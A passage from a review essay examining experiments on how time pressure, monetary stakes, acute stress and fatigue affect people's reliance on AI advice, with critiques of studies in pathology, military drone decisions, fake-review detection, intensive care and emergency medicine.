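The formula ignores the direction of a change, so changes unrelated to the AI can look like reliance. If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 40% and she then answers 20%, she has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.33. The researchers therefore also used a regression to estimate how strongly the final answer follows the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

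This supports the finding, but part of the apparent shift towards the AI could have another explanation. The experts seem to have assessed the same ten images under the countdown in both rounds, so their own estimates of those images were hurried too. A hurried estimate is a less reliable measure of what the expert thinks about an image, and a regression gives less weight to a less reliable measure.

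If the shift was real, it may have been as sensible as the sleep-deprived students' greater reliance on a good adviser. Experts working alone were less accurate with the countdown, though the difference was small and barely significant in a one-sided test. When they worked with the AI, their average error was only half a point larger with the countdown than without the countdown.

Time pressure hardly changed the experts' confidence. Rosbach and colleagues report a decrease from 3.65 to 3.63, equivalent to about six of the 280 ratings being one step lower. Having the AI made more difference, as average confidence was 3.30 when experts worked alone and 3.64 when they had the AI.

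The increased reliance fits the anchoring explanation better than it first appears to, because the pathology experts had probably forgotten most of their own estimates. They had given them two weeks earlier, whereas people in the experiments where more time increased reliance on the AI had given their own answer moments before. In the second round, the experts saw the AI's estimate with the image, so they probably started from it and stayed closer to it when hurried.

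### When the expert and the AI make the same mistake

Negative consultations don't include errors that the expert and the AI share, because there is no correct judgement to overturn, so Rosbach and colleagues analysed these separately. When the expert's estimate was wrong and the AI's was close to it and wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, compared with 0.43 when it was more than 15 points from the expert's mistaken estimate. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake (3.87 against 3.24). The researchers call this false confirmation, a form of confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

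The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Without the time limit, every 10 extra points between the expert's own estimate and the AI's left the final answer about 6.5 points further from the AI's. With the limit, the figure was 5.6 points. The hurried experts may have shown less bias towards their own opinions only because they gave those opinions less weight overall. An expert who moves closer to all of the AI's estimates, including those she disagrees with, will necessarily treat advice she agrees with and advice she disagrees with more alike, so the weaker bias is probably not a separate effect of time pressure.

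### Soldiers deciding whether to attack

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In half of the conditions, an AI made a recommendation after they read the scenario and before they decided.

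Some scenarios had a clear answer. An attack was justified if there were enemies and no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and unjustified if there were no enemies or too much risk. In the morally difficult scenarios, an attack offered a military advantage but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. After each decision, participants saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

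The researchers predicted that people would rely more on the AI when they had less time, and that this would change their decisions. The results did not confirm this. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that justified an attack, 1.8% of those that did not and 60.3% of the difficult ones. Only the type of scenario was reported to affect how often they attacked.

The share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, so this result doesn't show that time pressure left reliance unchanged. Suppose the AI recommends an attack in 60 of 100 difficult scenarios. An officer who always follows it will attack in 60, but an officer who ignores it may also attack in 60, though not the same ones. To measure reliance, researchers would need to know how often participants agreed with the AI. The published results don't include this or how often the AI was wrong.

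The prediction about responsibility did come true. The average responsibility rating fell from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. It also fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds, and time pressure had a clearer effect in the difficult scenarios. The researchers take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on automation. But these ratings include decisions that people made without the AI, and there is no sign in the results that the AI made the drop larger. Someone with only 4 seconds may feel less responsible simply because she has too little time to think.

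The difficult scenarios had no agreed right answer, so they could not have shown whether people catch the AI's errors. The clear scenarios would work well for this, because if the AI recommended an attack where no enemies were present, an officer who attacked would plainly have followed wrong advice. Including a few such recommendations under each time limit would test the prediction.

An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, described in the drone study's report, used a vehicle-selection task like the one in the study by Gegoff and colleagues. Participants detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25. This experiment provides better evidence than the drone experiment that a short time limit can leave errors unnoticed in a military-style task.

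### What experts add to an experiment

The main advantage of testing experts is that they bring the knowledge and habits of the real job. A volunteer may accept a wrong tumour estimate because they don't know what a tumour cell looks like, but this is unlikely to be why a pathologist accepts one. Experts also vary in experience, so researchers can study its effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that reliance was about 0.06 lower for each step up through four experience groups, from less than 5 years to more than 15. However, only two participants were in the lowest group, and people who rely less on an AI may reject its good advice too.

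The pathology experts seemed able to tell when the AI's estimate was better than their own. It had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Their true ability is probably smaller than these figures suggest. An expert whose first estimate was badly off by chance would tend to give a second one nearer the truth even without help, and therefore nearer to an accurate AI estimate.

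Professional expertise doesn't guarantee skill at a particular judgement. Tumour percentages are hard to estimate by eye, few pathologists are formally trained to do it, and experts working alone were wrong by about 14 percentage points on average. The soldiers in Brussels probably understood the military dilemmas better than online volunteers would, but they were not necessarily drone operators and may never have made such decisions under pressure.

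Comparing experts with other people on the same task would show what expertise changes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between people from the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to classify aircraft, gave a first answer and then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and its source could be highly confident or not. Since everyone did the same task, a difference between the groups would probably not come from the material. However, the two time limits are close together and only the practice trials had no limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat advice when they have plenty of time.

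Emergency medicine suits this research particularly well because its staff regularly make serious decisions in a hurry. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers on 12 simulated cases of injured patients. The participants had limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made more correct decisions when a display showed a summary of the patient's information and an AI recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions, and neither display slowed them down.

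This is encouraging evidence that hurried experts can benefit from imperfect advice. But all the participants were under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have caught more of the AI's errors with more time. The recommendation also came at the end of each case, when many participants had already made up their minds. Mastrianni and colleagues think it often prompted them to check that decision, which may be one reason they could use it without being misled too often.

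Studies of experts usually have few participants. The pathology researchers recruited volunteers through a professional network, and 3 of the 31 who finished the first round did not return for the second. Having each person work under every condition helps, but it doesn't make the remaining 28 a representative sample of pathologists. The 38 overturned judgements came from at most 28 people, so a few who relied heavily on the AI could have produced many of them.

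Online testing makes experts easier to reach, but it leaves out much of what their job involves. The pathologists had no clinical background information and no other views of the tissue, and they knew that no patient depended on their answers. They may have taken less care than usual, which would exaggerate their reliance on the AI. Time pressure in a real laboratory comes from a pile of waiting samples, which is more like a limit on total time than a countdown on each image.

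An online experiment can still record what experts check. The pathologists could switch on coloured dots marking the cells the AI had counted as tumour cells, which gave them a quick way to find out why its estimate looked too high. Logging who turned on the dots, and for which images, would show whether hurried experts skipped this check or looked at the AI's mistakes without recognising them.

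## Raised stakes and acute stress

The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment worked under time pressure, but their errors had no consequences for them. At work an error might do serious harm, and people call that pressure too. Besides time limits, "pressure" can refer to the stakes, meaning how much an error harms the person who makes it or someone else, or to acute stress, which speeds up the heart and releases hormones such as cortisol. Stakes and stress don't always occur together. An accountant may be calm while signing a large tax return, and a student may tremble while giving a speech to strangers even though nothing depends on it.

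### Why stakes and stress may have opposite effects

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the aid's diagnosis is wrong, and that checking one gauge would reveal the error. If a wrong repair costs her $1, checking the gauge is worth 5 cents. If a wrong repair costs her $100, checking is worth $5, and she should do it even if it takes a while.

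Higher stakes give her a reason to distrust the aid more only if missed errors become costlier relative to needless rejections.

Acute stress may reduce how much a person can take in. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) explains that stress impairs the prefrontal cortex, which directs attention and combines information, and that this can push people towards intuitive judgements. It describes research in which people who had taken hydrocortisone, a drug form of cortisol, did worse on a test that pits analysis against intuition. A plausible but wrong diagnosis poses a similar problem, because it feels right until the operator works through the readings.

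Narrower attention doesn't necessarily reduce checking, though, because an operator who treats checking as part of her main task may neglect other things instead.

Raised stakes and acute stress are hard to separate, since the threat of a loss can itself be stressful. McGuire and Bernkopf therefore paid people for right answers and deducted nothing for wrong ones.

### Losing money over hotel reviews

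Haduong and Smith raised the stakes with money. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three conditions, in random order:

| Condition | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Gains $0.50 | Costs nothing |
| Payment pressure | Gains $0.50 | Costs $0.80 |
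| Time pressure | Gains $0.50 if given within 30 seconds | Costs nothing |

Under payment pressure, a right answer was worth $1.30 more than a wrong one, instead of $0.50 more. People were right only about 55% of the time, so a typical participant would lose about 70 cents over the eight reviews instead of gaining $2.20. The condition therefore combined larger stakes with the experience of losing money, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed to top up anyone whose pay fell below a minimum hourly wage, so participants who kept that in mind had less to fear.

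The AI was a simple text classifier with an accuracy of about 86%. Its mistakes were real, but Haduong and Smith selected 12 reviews it had classified correctly and 12 it had got wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would therefore have scored 50%, the same as guessing between the two possible answers would give on average. The advice could help only if something in the review or the AI's explanation showed when to believe it.

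One group saw no explanation. A second saw the text with the words that had influenced the classifier highlighted, and a third saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to justify the classifier's answer, so its explanations supported wrong answers as well as right ones.

The researchers measured RAIR (how often people with a wrong first answer switched to the AI's right one) and RSR (how often people with a right first answer kept it against wrong advice). Compared with the baseline condition, pressure had these effects:

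| Explanation | Payment pressure | Time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | RAIR about the same, RSR about 6% lower | RAIR about the same, RSR lower |
| Highlighted words | RAIR higher, RSR about the same | Both lower |
| ChatGPT's text | RAIR about 5% lower, RSR about 8% lower | Both lower |

Only three of these differences were statistically significant, all among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations. Payment pressure lowered their RSR, and time pressure lowered both measures. This group had used the AI's advice best without pressure, but lost that advantage under pressure.

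Payment pressure apparently made people more careful. They took 40% longer to give their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The reviews contain too little evidence for extra effort to help much, and several participants said they had guessed because they found nothing to base an answer on.

Haduong and Smith suspect that payment pressure made people more sceptical of ChatGPT's rather generic explanations. Scepticism could explain why they followed right advice less often, but not why their RSR fell, since it should also have helped them resist wrong advice.

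The researchers' explanation for the time-pressure result has a similar problem. They conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But if people had simply deferred to the AI, they would also have accepted more of its right answers, and RAIR would have risen. Both measures fell, so the hurried participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. They also had time to spare, averaging about 20 seconds per review under a 30-second limit, compared with about 30 seconds without a limit.

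The paper's accuracy figures can't settle this because they are identical for all three explanation groups. That must be a mistake, since the paper also reports that people who saw ChatGPT's text differed significantly from the others.

The researchers recorded neither heart rate nor self-rated stress, so no measurement showed that anyone was stressed, although two participants wrote that they were determined not to lose their bonus. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk with two standard questionnaires, and 65% of participants were classified as risk-loving on one while 70% were classified as risk-averse on the other. An experimenter selecting cautious people for a study would therefore choose very different people depending on the questionnaire.

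### Why the conclusion changed

Haduong and Smith concluded in the first version of their paper that pressure improves people's use of AI advice. In the latest version, they report mixed and mostly negative effects and reject their prediction that the threat of losing money would help.

Part of the change probably comes from a new condition, in which participants saw ChatGPT explanations. These explanations date from January 2025, after the first version of the paper appeared. In the latest version, pressure significantly affected reliance only in the group that saw them, so without that group the paper would report no reliable harm from pressure.

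This explains the source of the harm, but not what happened to the original benefit. Neither the group without explanations nor the group with highlighted words improved significantly under payment pressure. The simplest reading is that the first result did not hold up. Each person's RSR is calculated from only about two reviews per condition, so it varies a lot by chance. Anyone citing the paper as evidence that pressure helps should check which version they have read.

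### Producing acute stress

The best-known method of inducing acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. A person prepares a speech, gives it to a panel that shows no encouragement, and then does mental arithmetic aloud. In McGuire and Bernkopf's version, each phase lasted five minutes. PsyPost's *A new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive* describes a group version with five minutes of preparation, a 12-minute speech and eight minutes of arithmetic before a jury in white coats. The test produces strong reactions because people can't control what happens and know that others are judging them.

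| Method | What the person experiences | How long the effect lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech and arithmetic | A judging panel, for 15 to 25 minutes | Heart rate settles within minutes of the end. Cortisol peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the start and fades over the next hour or so |
| Cold water | A hand in near-freezing water, for up to about three minutes | Pain and raised blood pressure pass quickly. Cortisol may rise for a while, mostly if someone is watching |
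| Threat of shock | A signal that a shock could come at any moment | As long as the signal is on, so the experimenter can switch it on and off within a session |
| Loud noise | Noise during the task itself | Mostly as long as the noise continues, though people may get used to it |

These durations matter because tasks differ in length. A set of 24 hotel reviews fits into the half hour after a speech test. A session in the Berlin life-support simulation lasted four hours, and the aid gave its wrong diagnosis near the end. If an experimenter put the speech before such a session, the students would probably have recovered long before the aid's error. Noise or the threat of shock would suit a long session better, or the experimenter could plant the error earlier.

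People may also behave differently at different times after the same stressor. In an experiment reported in *To trust, or not to trust?*, people faced one of two stressors, only one of which involved social judgement, and then played a trust game after a short or long delay. Stress reduced trust overall, but people whose bodies reacted in certain ways trusted more, a difference that a group average can hide.

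Researchers check the stress response in three main ways. Cortisol in saliva is good evidence of a hormonal response, but it lags behind the event by many minutes. Because cortisol also follows a daily rhythm, McGuire and Bernkopf tested everyone after noon, and they asked people not to eat, drink, smoke or exercise for an hour beforehand. Heart rate responds within seconds, but it also rises when someone stands up to speak. Self-ratings are quick and cheap, but people may guess what the researcher expects. As with sleepiness, careful researchers use at least two measures.

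The speech test has a drawback in research on advice, because most people feel they did badly. Someone who has just failed at arithmetic in front of a jury may follow the AI because she doubts her own judgement, even after her body has calmed down. Researchers often use an easy speech without an audience as the comparison, but this does not remove the problem. Adding a group that fails at a difficult task in private might improve the comparison.

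For operational work, a stressor within the task may be more realistic than giving a speech beforehand. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues compared bodily and self-reported stress in 120 people who faced time pressure alone, with noise, or with social evaluation during a simulated task. Such comparisons help researchers choose a stressor before they add an AI system to the experiment.

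### Stress, pay and two AI partners

McGuire and Bernkopf varied stakes and stress separately, so their design is the most useful for telling the two apart. Their 80 participants, nearly all on active military duty, took either the speech test or a harmless version of it. Half knew each right answer would earn 40 cents, and the others didn't find out until the end.

In each of 100 trials, participants predicted the next number (1, 2 or 3) in a sequence, saw an AI partner's prediction and then gave a final answer. They switched between two AI partners every ten trials. The researchers described both as about 90% reliable, but one was right only 60% of the time, which participants had to discover from the results.

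The stress test worked. Cortisol was clearly higher in the stressed group in the last two saliva samples, and anxiety scores rose by almost 10 points in that group but did not rise significantly in the other.

Stress had no significant overall effect on how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs, and neither did pay. People did follow the better partner more often. In their abstract, McGuire and Bernkopf nevertheless state that both stress and motivation affected reliance on the better AI. This rests on the 63 men, whom they analysed separately:

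- Among men who didn't know about the pay, the stressed ones followed the better AI less often than the unstressed ones.
- Among stressed men, those who knew about the pay followed the better AI more often than those who didn't.
- Stressed men who knew about the pay followed the better AI 27 percentage points more often than the worse one. For stressed men who didn't know, the gap was only 10 points.

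If these differences are real, stress made unpaid men slower to recognise a good partner, and pay restored their attention. This would be disuse, the opposite of blind trust in a machine. But each combination of stress and pay contained only about 16 men, partly because COVID closures kept the sample smaller than planned. The researchers also looked at men alone because their results differed from the combined ones. Subgroups chosen this way often show differences by chance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

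The response times fit the idea that stakes make people think harder. People took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it, and the slowest decisions came from stressed people who knew about the pay and rejected its answer. They may have been weighing the advice more carefully, or just been uncomfortable disagreeing with it.

The experiment can't show whether stressed people miss more errors, because its measure of reliance counts following right and wrong advice together. Matching how often one follows a partner to the partner's accuracy isn't the best strategy, although McGuire and Bernkopf treat following the 90% partner close to 90% of the time as a sign of good judgement. People disagreed with their partners 56% of the time, about what one would expect if they were right half of the time alone and their errors were independent of the AI's. A rough calculation on those assumptions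 suggests that the better partner was right in about 86% of disagreements, so people with no other information should have followed it every time. The worse partner was right in about 50% of disagreements, and the person's own first answer in 33%. Following the worse partner more often could therefore have raised people's scores while also making them accept more of its errors. Researchers could separate these effects by calculating misuse and disuse from the recorded decisions.

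### Less trust but no less reliance

Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) used a gentler method in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*. Thirty-six people read a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 scenario and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. They then planned a day in quarantine and chose supplies for themselves and for a group, with an AI adviser that recommended one of four options.

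The severe scenario raised both negative feelings and skin conductance, while the moderate one raised only negative feelings. People who had read the severe scenario trusted the AI less, rating their trust at 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 after the mild one. Yet they were no less willing to adopt its choices.

When choosing supplies for a group, participants in the high-stress group accepted 55% of the recommendations that differed from their own choice, compared with 30% among those given the mild scenario. With 12 people in each group, this difference was not significant, and the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 50 percentage points. In interviews, six of the 12 people in the high-stress group described leaning towards the AI's advice when others would bear the consequences. If that pattern is real, it may require both high stakes and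 stress. A bad choice for a group harms more people, but the low-stress group faced the same decisions and did not describe leaning towards the AI's advice.

Yang and colleagues consider their stress method inadequate because it relied on imagination. A bigger limitation for research on missed errors is that the questions had no right answers, so nobody could catch the AI making a mistake, and accepting its advice was neither good nor bad.

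### Noise in the spacecraft simulation

Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011) used the same simulation as the Berlin laboratory to study automation under noise in *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*. They trained 60 people for four hours and then tested them for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. Participants could change how much of the work the automation did. One group decided freely when to do so, a second received prompts to consider it, and a third had to make a choice at set moments.

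All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation in noise. Forcing people to choose was marginally better than the other two. A later experiment with 36 people compared this kind of user control with automation that adjusted itself, either after certain events or when performance dropped. No arrangement was clearly better for performance, but people who controlled the automation managed the system more actively.

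Handing more work to automation under noise is a sensible way to protect the main task, and the compensatory control model would predict it. But a wrong action by the automation could then do more damage, because the person has given it a larger role when she has less attention to spare. In *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress* (Singh and Ramchurn, 2023), people worked with automated agents under time pressure and distracting sounds, and narrowed their attention to immediate concerns. They could easily miss a failure outside those concerns, but an experimenter would have to plant one to test this.

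### The missing experiment on wrong advice

No experiment described here has both verified a stress response in participants and reported how many planted errors they missed that they could have found by checking. A student project, *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, plans to measure both compliance and error detection under stress. It predicts that stressed people will comply more, especially if they believe the system is AI.

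The Berlin simulation could fill the gap with four groups of rested people. Half would take the speech test and half the harmless version. In each half, some would lose a substantial bonus if they ordered a wrong repair. The aid would give a run of correct diagnoses, then a wrong one about 30 minutes after the start of the speech, while cortisol was still high. A click log would show whether the threatened loss made people open more gauges and whether stress made them open fewer. A minor warning would also appear at the edge of the screen. If stressed people open every gauge but miss that warning, their attention has narrowed onto the diagnosis, and they may catch the aid's error as often as anyone else.

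## Laboratory, simulator and live work compared

In the Berlin simulation, the aid's diagnosis appears on the screen and the student has to respond to it, so researchers can tell whether a stressed or sleep-deprived student checks it. At work, people can often ignore the aid. Emergency doctors in Haifa who had an AI system available opened it less often as the weeks passed, and also late in their shifts. Researchers would have missed this in an experiment that showed everyone the advice. But they can use an experiment with planted errors to test whether tired doctors miss the system's mistakes, which they can't learn from the hospital's figures.

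### What each setting controls

| | Online task | Laboratory simulation | High-fidelity simulator with professionals | Live work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over fatigue | Weak, since researchers can set a time limit but can't easily confirm who slept | Strong, since researchers choose the hour and the time awake | Possible, but professionals rarely have a free night | Very little, since the rota decides who is tired and when |
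| Known right answers | Yes | Yes, since researchers create each fault | Mostly, where experts agree | Often only later, and sometimes never |
| Number of AI errors | As many as researchers want | As many as researchers want | A few per person | As few as the AI makes, perhaps 1 in 100 |
| Real consequences | A small payment | A small payment | Embarrassment in front of colleagues | Harm to patients or passengers |
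| Participants' skill | Usually low | A few hours of training | Professional | Professional, with their usual tools and habits |
| Cost | A few dollars per person | High, for training and overnight supervision | High, for staff time, actors and equipment | Low per decision, but permissions and safeguards take a lot of work |

Some experiments combine features of more than one column. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells were experts tested online. The navy's sonar operators did a task from their own job through a sleepless night, but the researchers controlled the night and no ship was at risk.

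*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a study using a high-fidelity simulator. The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses and prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

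The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which gives a pooled d′ of about 1.5. The researchers report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. The 29% does not include such cases, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

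This is a much better detection rate than many experiments with volunteers have found, but the errors were unusually easy to catch. Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme and acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop a bad recommendation. The doctors also had no time pressure, and a third of the advice was wrong. Eye-tracking data, available for half the doctors, showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not go back to the monitor or chart any more often. They had probably seen enough the first time to reject an extreme dose, though they might have needed to look again to catch a slightly wrong one.

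Realistic cases also make the right answer less certain. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis, so the researchers relied on agreement among doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. In the Berlin simulation, the researchers caused the valve fault themselves, so they knew the right answer.

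### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

SHAKED is a decision aid, built on several large language models, that reads emergency patients' records and suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week evaluation of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

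Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the reduction compounds each hour. At that rate, a doctor who opened SHAKED for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

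Yesil attributes the four-week fall in use from 68% to 30% directly to fatigue during shifts. But doctors start each shift afresh, so the decline within shifts could explain the four-week decline only if shifts had become longer or more tiring. More likely, the novelty wore off or doctors learned where the system was useful. They had nearly three times the odds of using it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing their cases.

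Even the decline within shifts may not be due to tiredness, because the researchers did not assign doctors to particular hours of a shift. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), which appears to describe this evaluation, classifies it as an observational study of two wings of the department. A doctor who starts at 8 a.m. has worked for eight hours by 4 p.m., but by then the waiting room may also be fuller, she may be finishing with earlier patients instead of diagnosing new ones, and she has already seen what SHAKED produces for common complaints. Each of these could make a fully alert doctor open SHAKED less often. Yesil mentions no measure of sleepiness that could help separate these effects from tiredness.

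Comparing doctors at the same time of day would help separate the effect of hours worked from the effects of time of day and crowding. At 4 p.m., a doctor who started at 8 a.m. and one who started at 2 p.m. are working in the same crowded department, but the first has worked six hours longer. The comparison would be stronger if the hospital randomly assigned start times among doctors willing to work either shift.

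Access to the AI is easier to assign at random than fatigue. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned access at 16 clinics in Kenya. A trial like this can show whether an AI system helps patients, but it doesn't make tired and rested doctors comparable, because who is tired still depends on the rota.

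A comparison unit is valuable in any case. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that SHAKED had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. In the evaluation, patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. The measures aren't identical, but the evaluation's results are much less encouraging.

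### Non-use and missed errors

A doctor who doesn't open SHAKED can neither follow its wrong advice nor catch its errors, so the fall in use is not evidence about misuse. It resembles disuse in that most of the unopened advice was probably good, but differs in that the doctors did not consider the advice and reject it.

Doctors may ignore an aid to save effort, the same motive that people expect to cause blind trust. In most laboratory tasks, accepting the advice is easiest because it is already on the screen. A doctor in an emergency department has to open another window and read the advice, which takes more effort than ignoring it. The compensatory control model also predicts non-use, since a doctor under strain would protect patient care and drop optional tasks. The Haifa result can't distinguish between these two explanations, but it suggests that tired people may respond to an aid very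 differently depending on whether using it or ignoring it takes more effort.

Even if every doctor had opened SHAKED for every patient, there would have been few errors to miss. If 1 output in 100 is wrong, 500 consultations contain about 5 wrong outputs. Assuming that doctors open wrong outputs as often as right ones, they would see about 3.4 of these on average if they opened the system 68% of the time, and 1.5 if they opened it 30% of the time. At the lower rate, there is about a 22% chance that nobody sees a wrong output. A comparison of the first and second halves of shifts would then be based on about one error in each half.

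The 1% figure is uncertain too. Reviewers found one inappropriate output in a sample of 100, so the true rate could be anywhere from well below 0.1% to more than 5%. In 500 consultations, that could mean anywhere from almost no wrong outputs to about 27. The fact that no patients were harmed is reassuring about SHAKED itself, but with so few errors and so many doctors not looking, it is very weak evidence of how well doctors catch its mistakes.

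### What is lost when everyone has to look

Many experiments display the AI's advice automatically, which removes the choice the Haifa doctors had. In the simulated ward, each doctor saw the AI's recommendation and had to answer questions about it. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, the recommendation appeared at the end of each case in the condition that included one. Their review of earlier work lists reasons why clinicians reject such systems: they think they don't need them, they expect extra effort when they have no time to spare, or they want to keep control of the decision. A clinician with any of these objections still sees the advice in such experiments.

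Forcing people to look can reverse the apparent effect of fatigue. The example below combines the falling use of SHAKED with the acceptance rates of the rested group and tired group A from the earlier hypothetical experiment.

| | Rested doctor | Tired doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the AI's output | 68% | 30% |
| Accepts wrong advice after opening it | 40% | 60% |
| Accepts correct advice after opening it | 90% | 96% |
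| Share of all wrong advice that she follows | 27% | 18% |
| Share of all correct advice that she follows | 61% | 29% |

At work, the tired doctor seldom looks at the AI's output, so she would follow less wrong advice than the rested doctor but would also lose more than half of the benefit of the correct advice. An experimenter who showed both doctors every output would find instead that tiredness raised misuse from 40% to 60%, and might conclude that the AI becomes more dangerous at the end of a shift. Training the tired doctor to be sceptical would address a problem that she rarely has, and might lead her to stop using the system altogether.

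At work, a tired doctor may open the system mainly when she is unsure, and an unsure doctor is more likely to accept what she reads. Her rate of misuse could then be higher than the 60% in the forced-use experiment.

Researchers could keep the advice closed until the participant opens it, and record both the opening and the decision. On each case, the software could also ask whether the doctor wants to see the AI's output, then show it to everyone who says yes and a random half of those who say no. This would show whether doctors who usually decline advice would catch its errors if they saw it. The question might make doctors think about the advice more than they normally would, so another group should have an ordinary button and no question.

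An experiment should sometimes show the AI's answer to every participant. For example, a hospital may plan to display it automatically at the top of every record, where doctors can't easily avoid it.

### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports deliberately add rare events to real work. Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. A message then tells her whether the threat was fictional, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. A message also appears if she fails to spot a projected item in time. She or a colleague then examines the bag again without the fictional item, so it can distract them from a real threat only briefly.

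Threat image projection, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, measures how well airport screeners find threats, usually without any advice. To test automation bias, an airport could add a knife to the X-ray of a bag that an automatic detector had marked as safe. The screener would then face a planted error by the detector, with no real knife in the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) used about 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners over four years, to examine how well projection measures performance. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a moderately reliable score. That is enough to compare groups, but they recommend using more images before an employer sends someone for extra training.

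They also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats were also more likely to find real items, and an increase of one standard deviation in their score raised the odds by almost half. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. Projected threats are therefore useful for comparing people or tracking changes, but the resulting detection rate is probably too high.

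One reason may be that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can get a good score without getting better at finding weapons.

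If a researcher writes false claims into an AI summary by hand, readers may recognise them because they are cruder than the AI's own errors or slightly different in style. It is safer to collect errors that the AI has actually made and confirm the correct answers before using them, although this takes longer.

### Planted cancers in a real screening service

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. They gave the images invented names and dates and made sure that no result could enter the official records. Each radiologist saw about eight of them. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from roughly 0.3% to 1%, so cancer was still rare.

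Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | In normal work, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so most of the misses were not due to invisible tumours. Excluding cases that a radiologist had seen before did not change the pattern, so the results did not depend on readers remembering cases.

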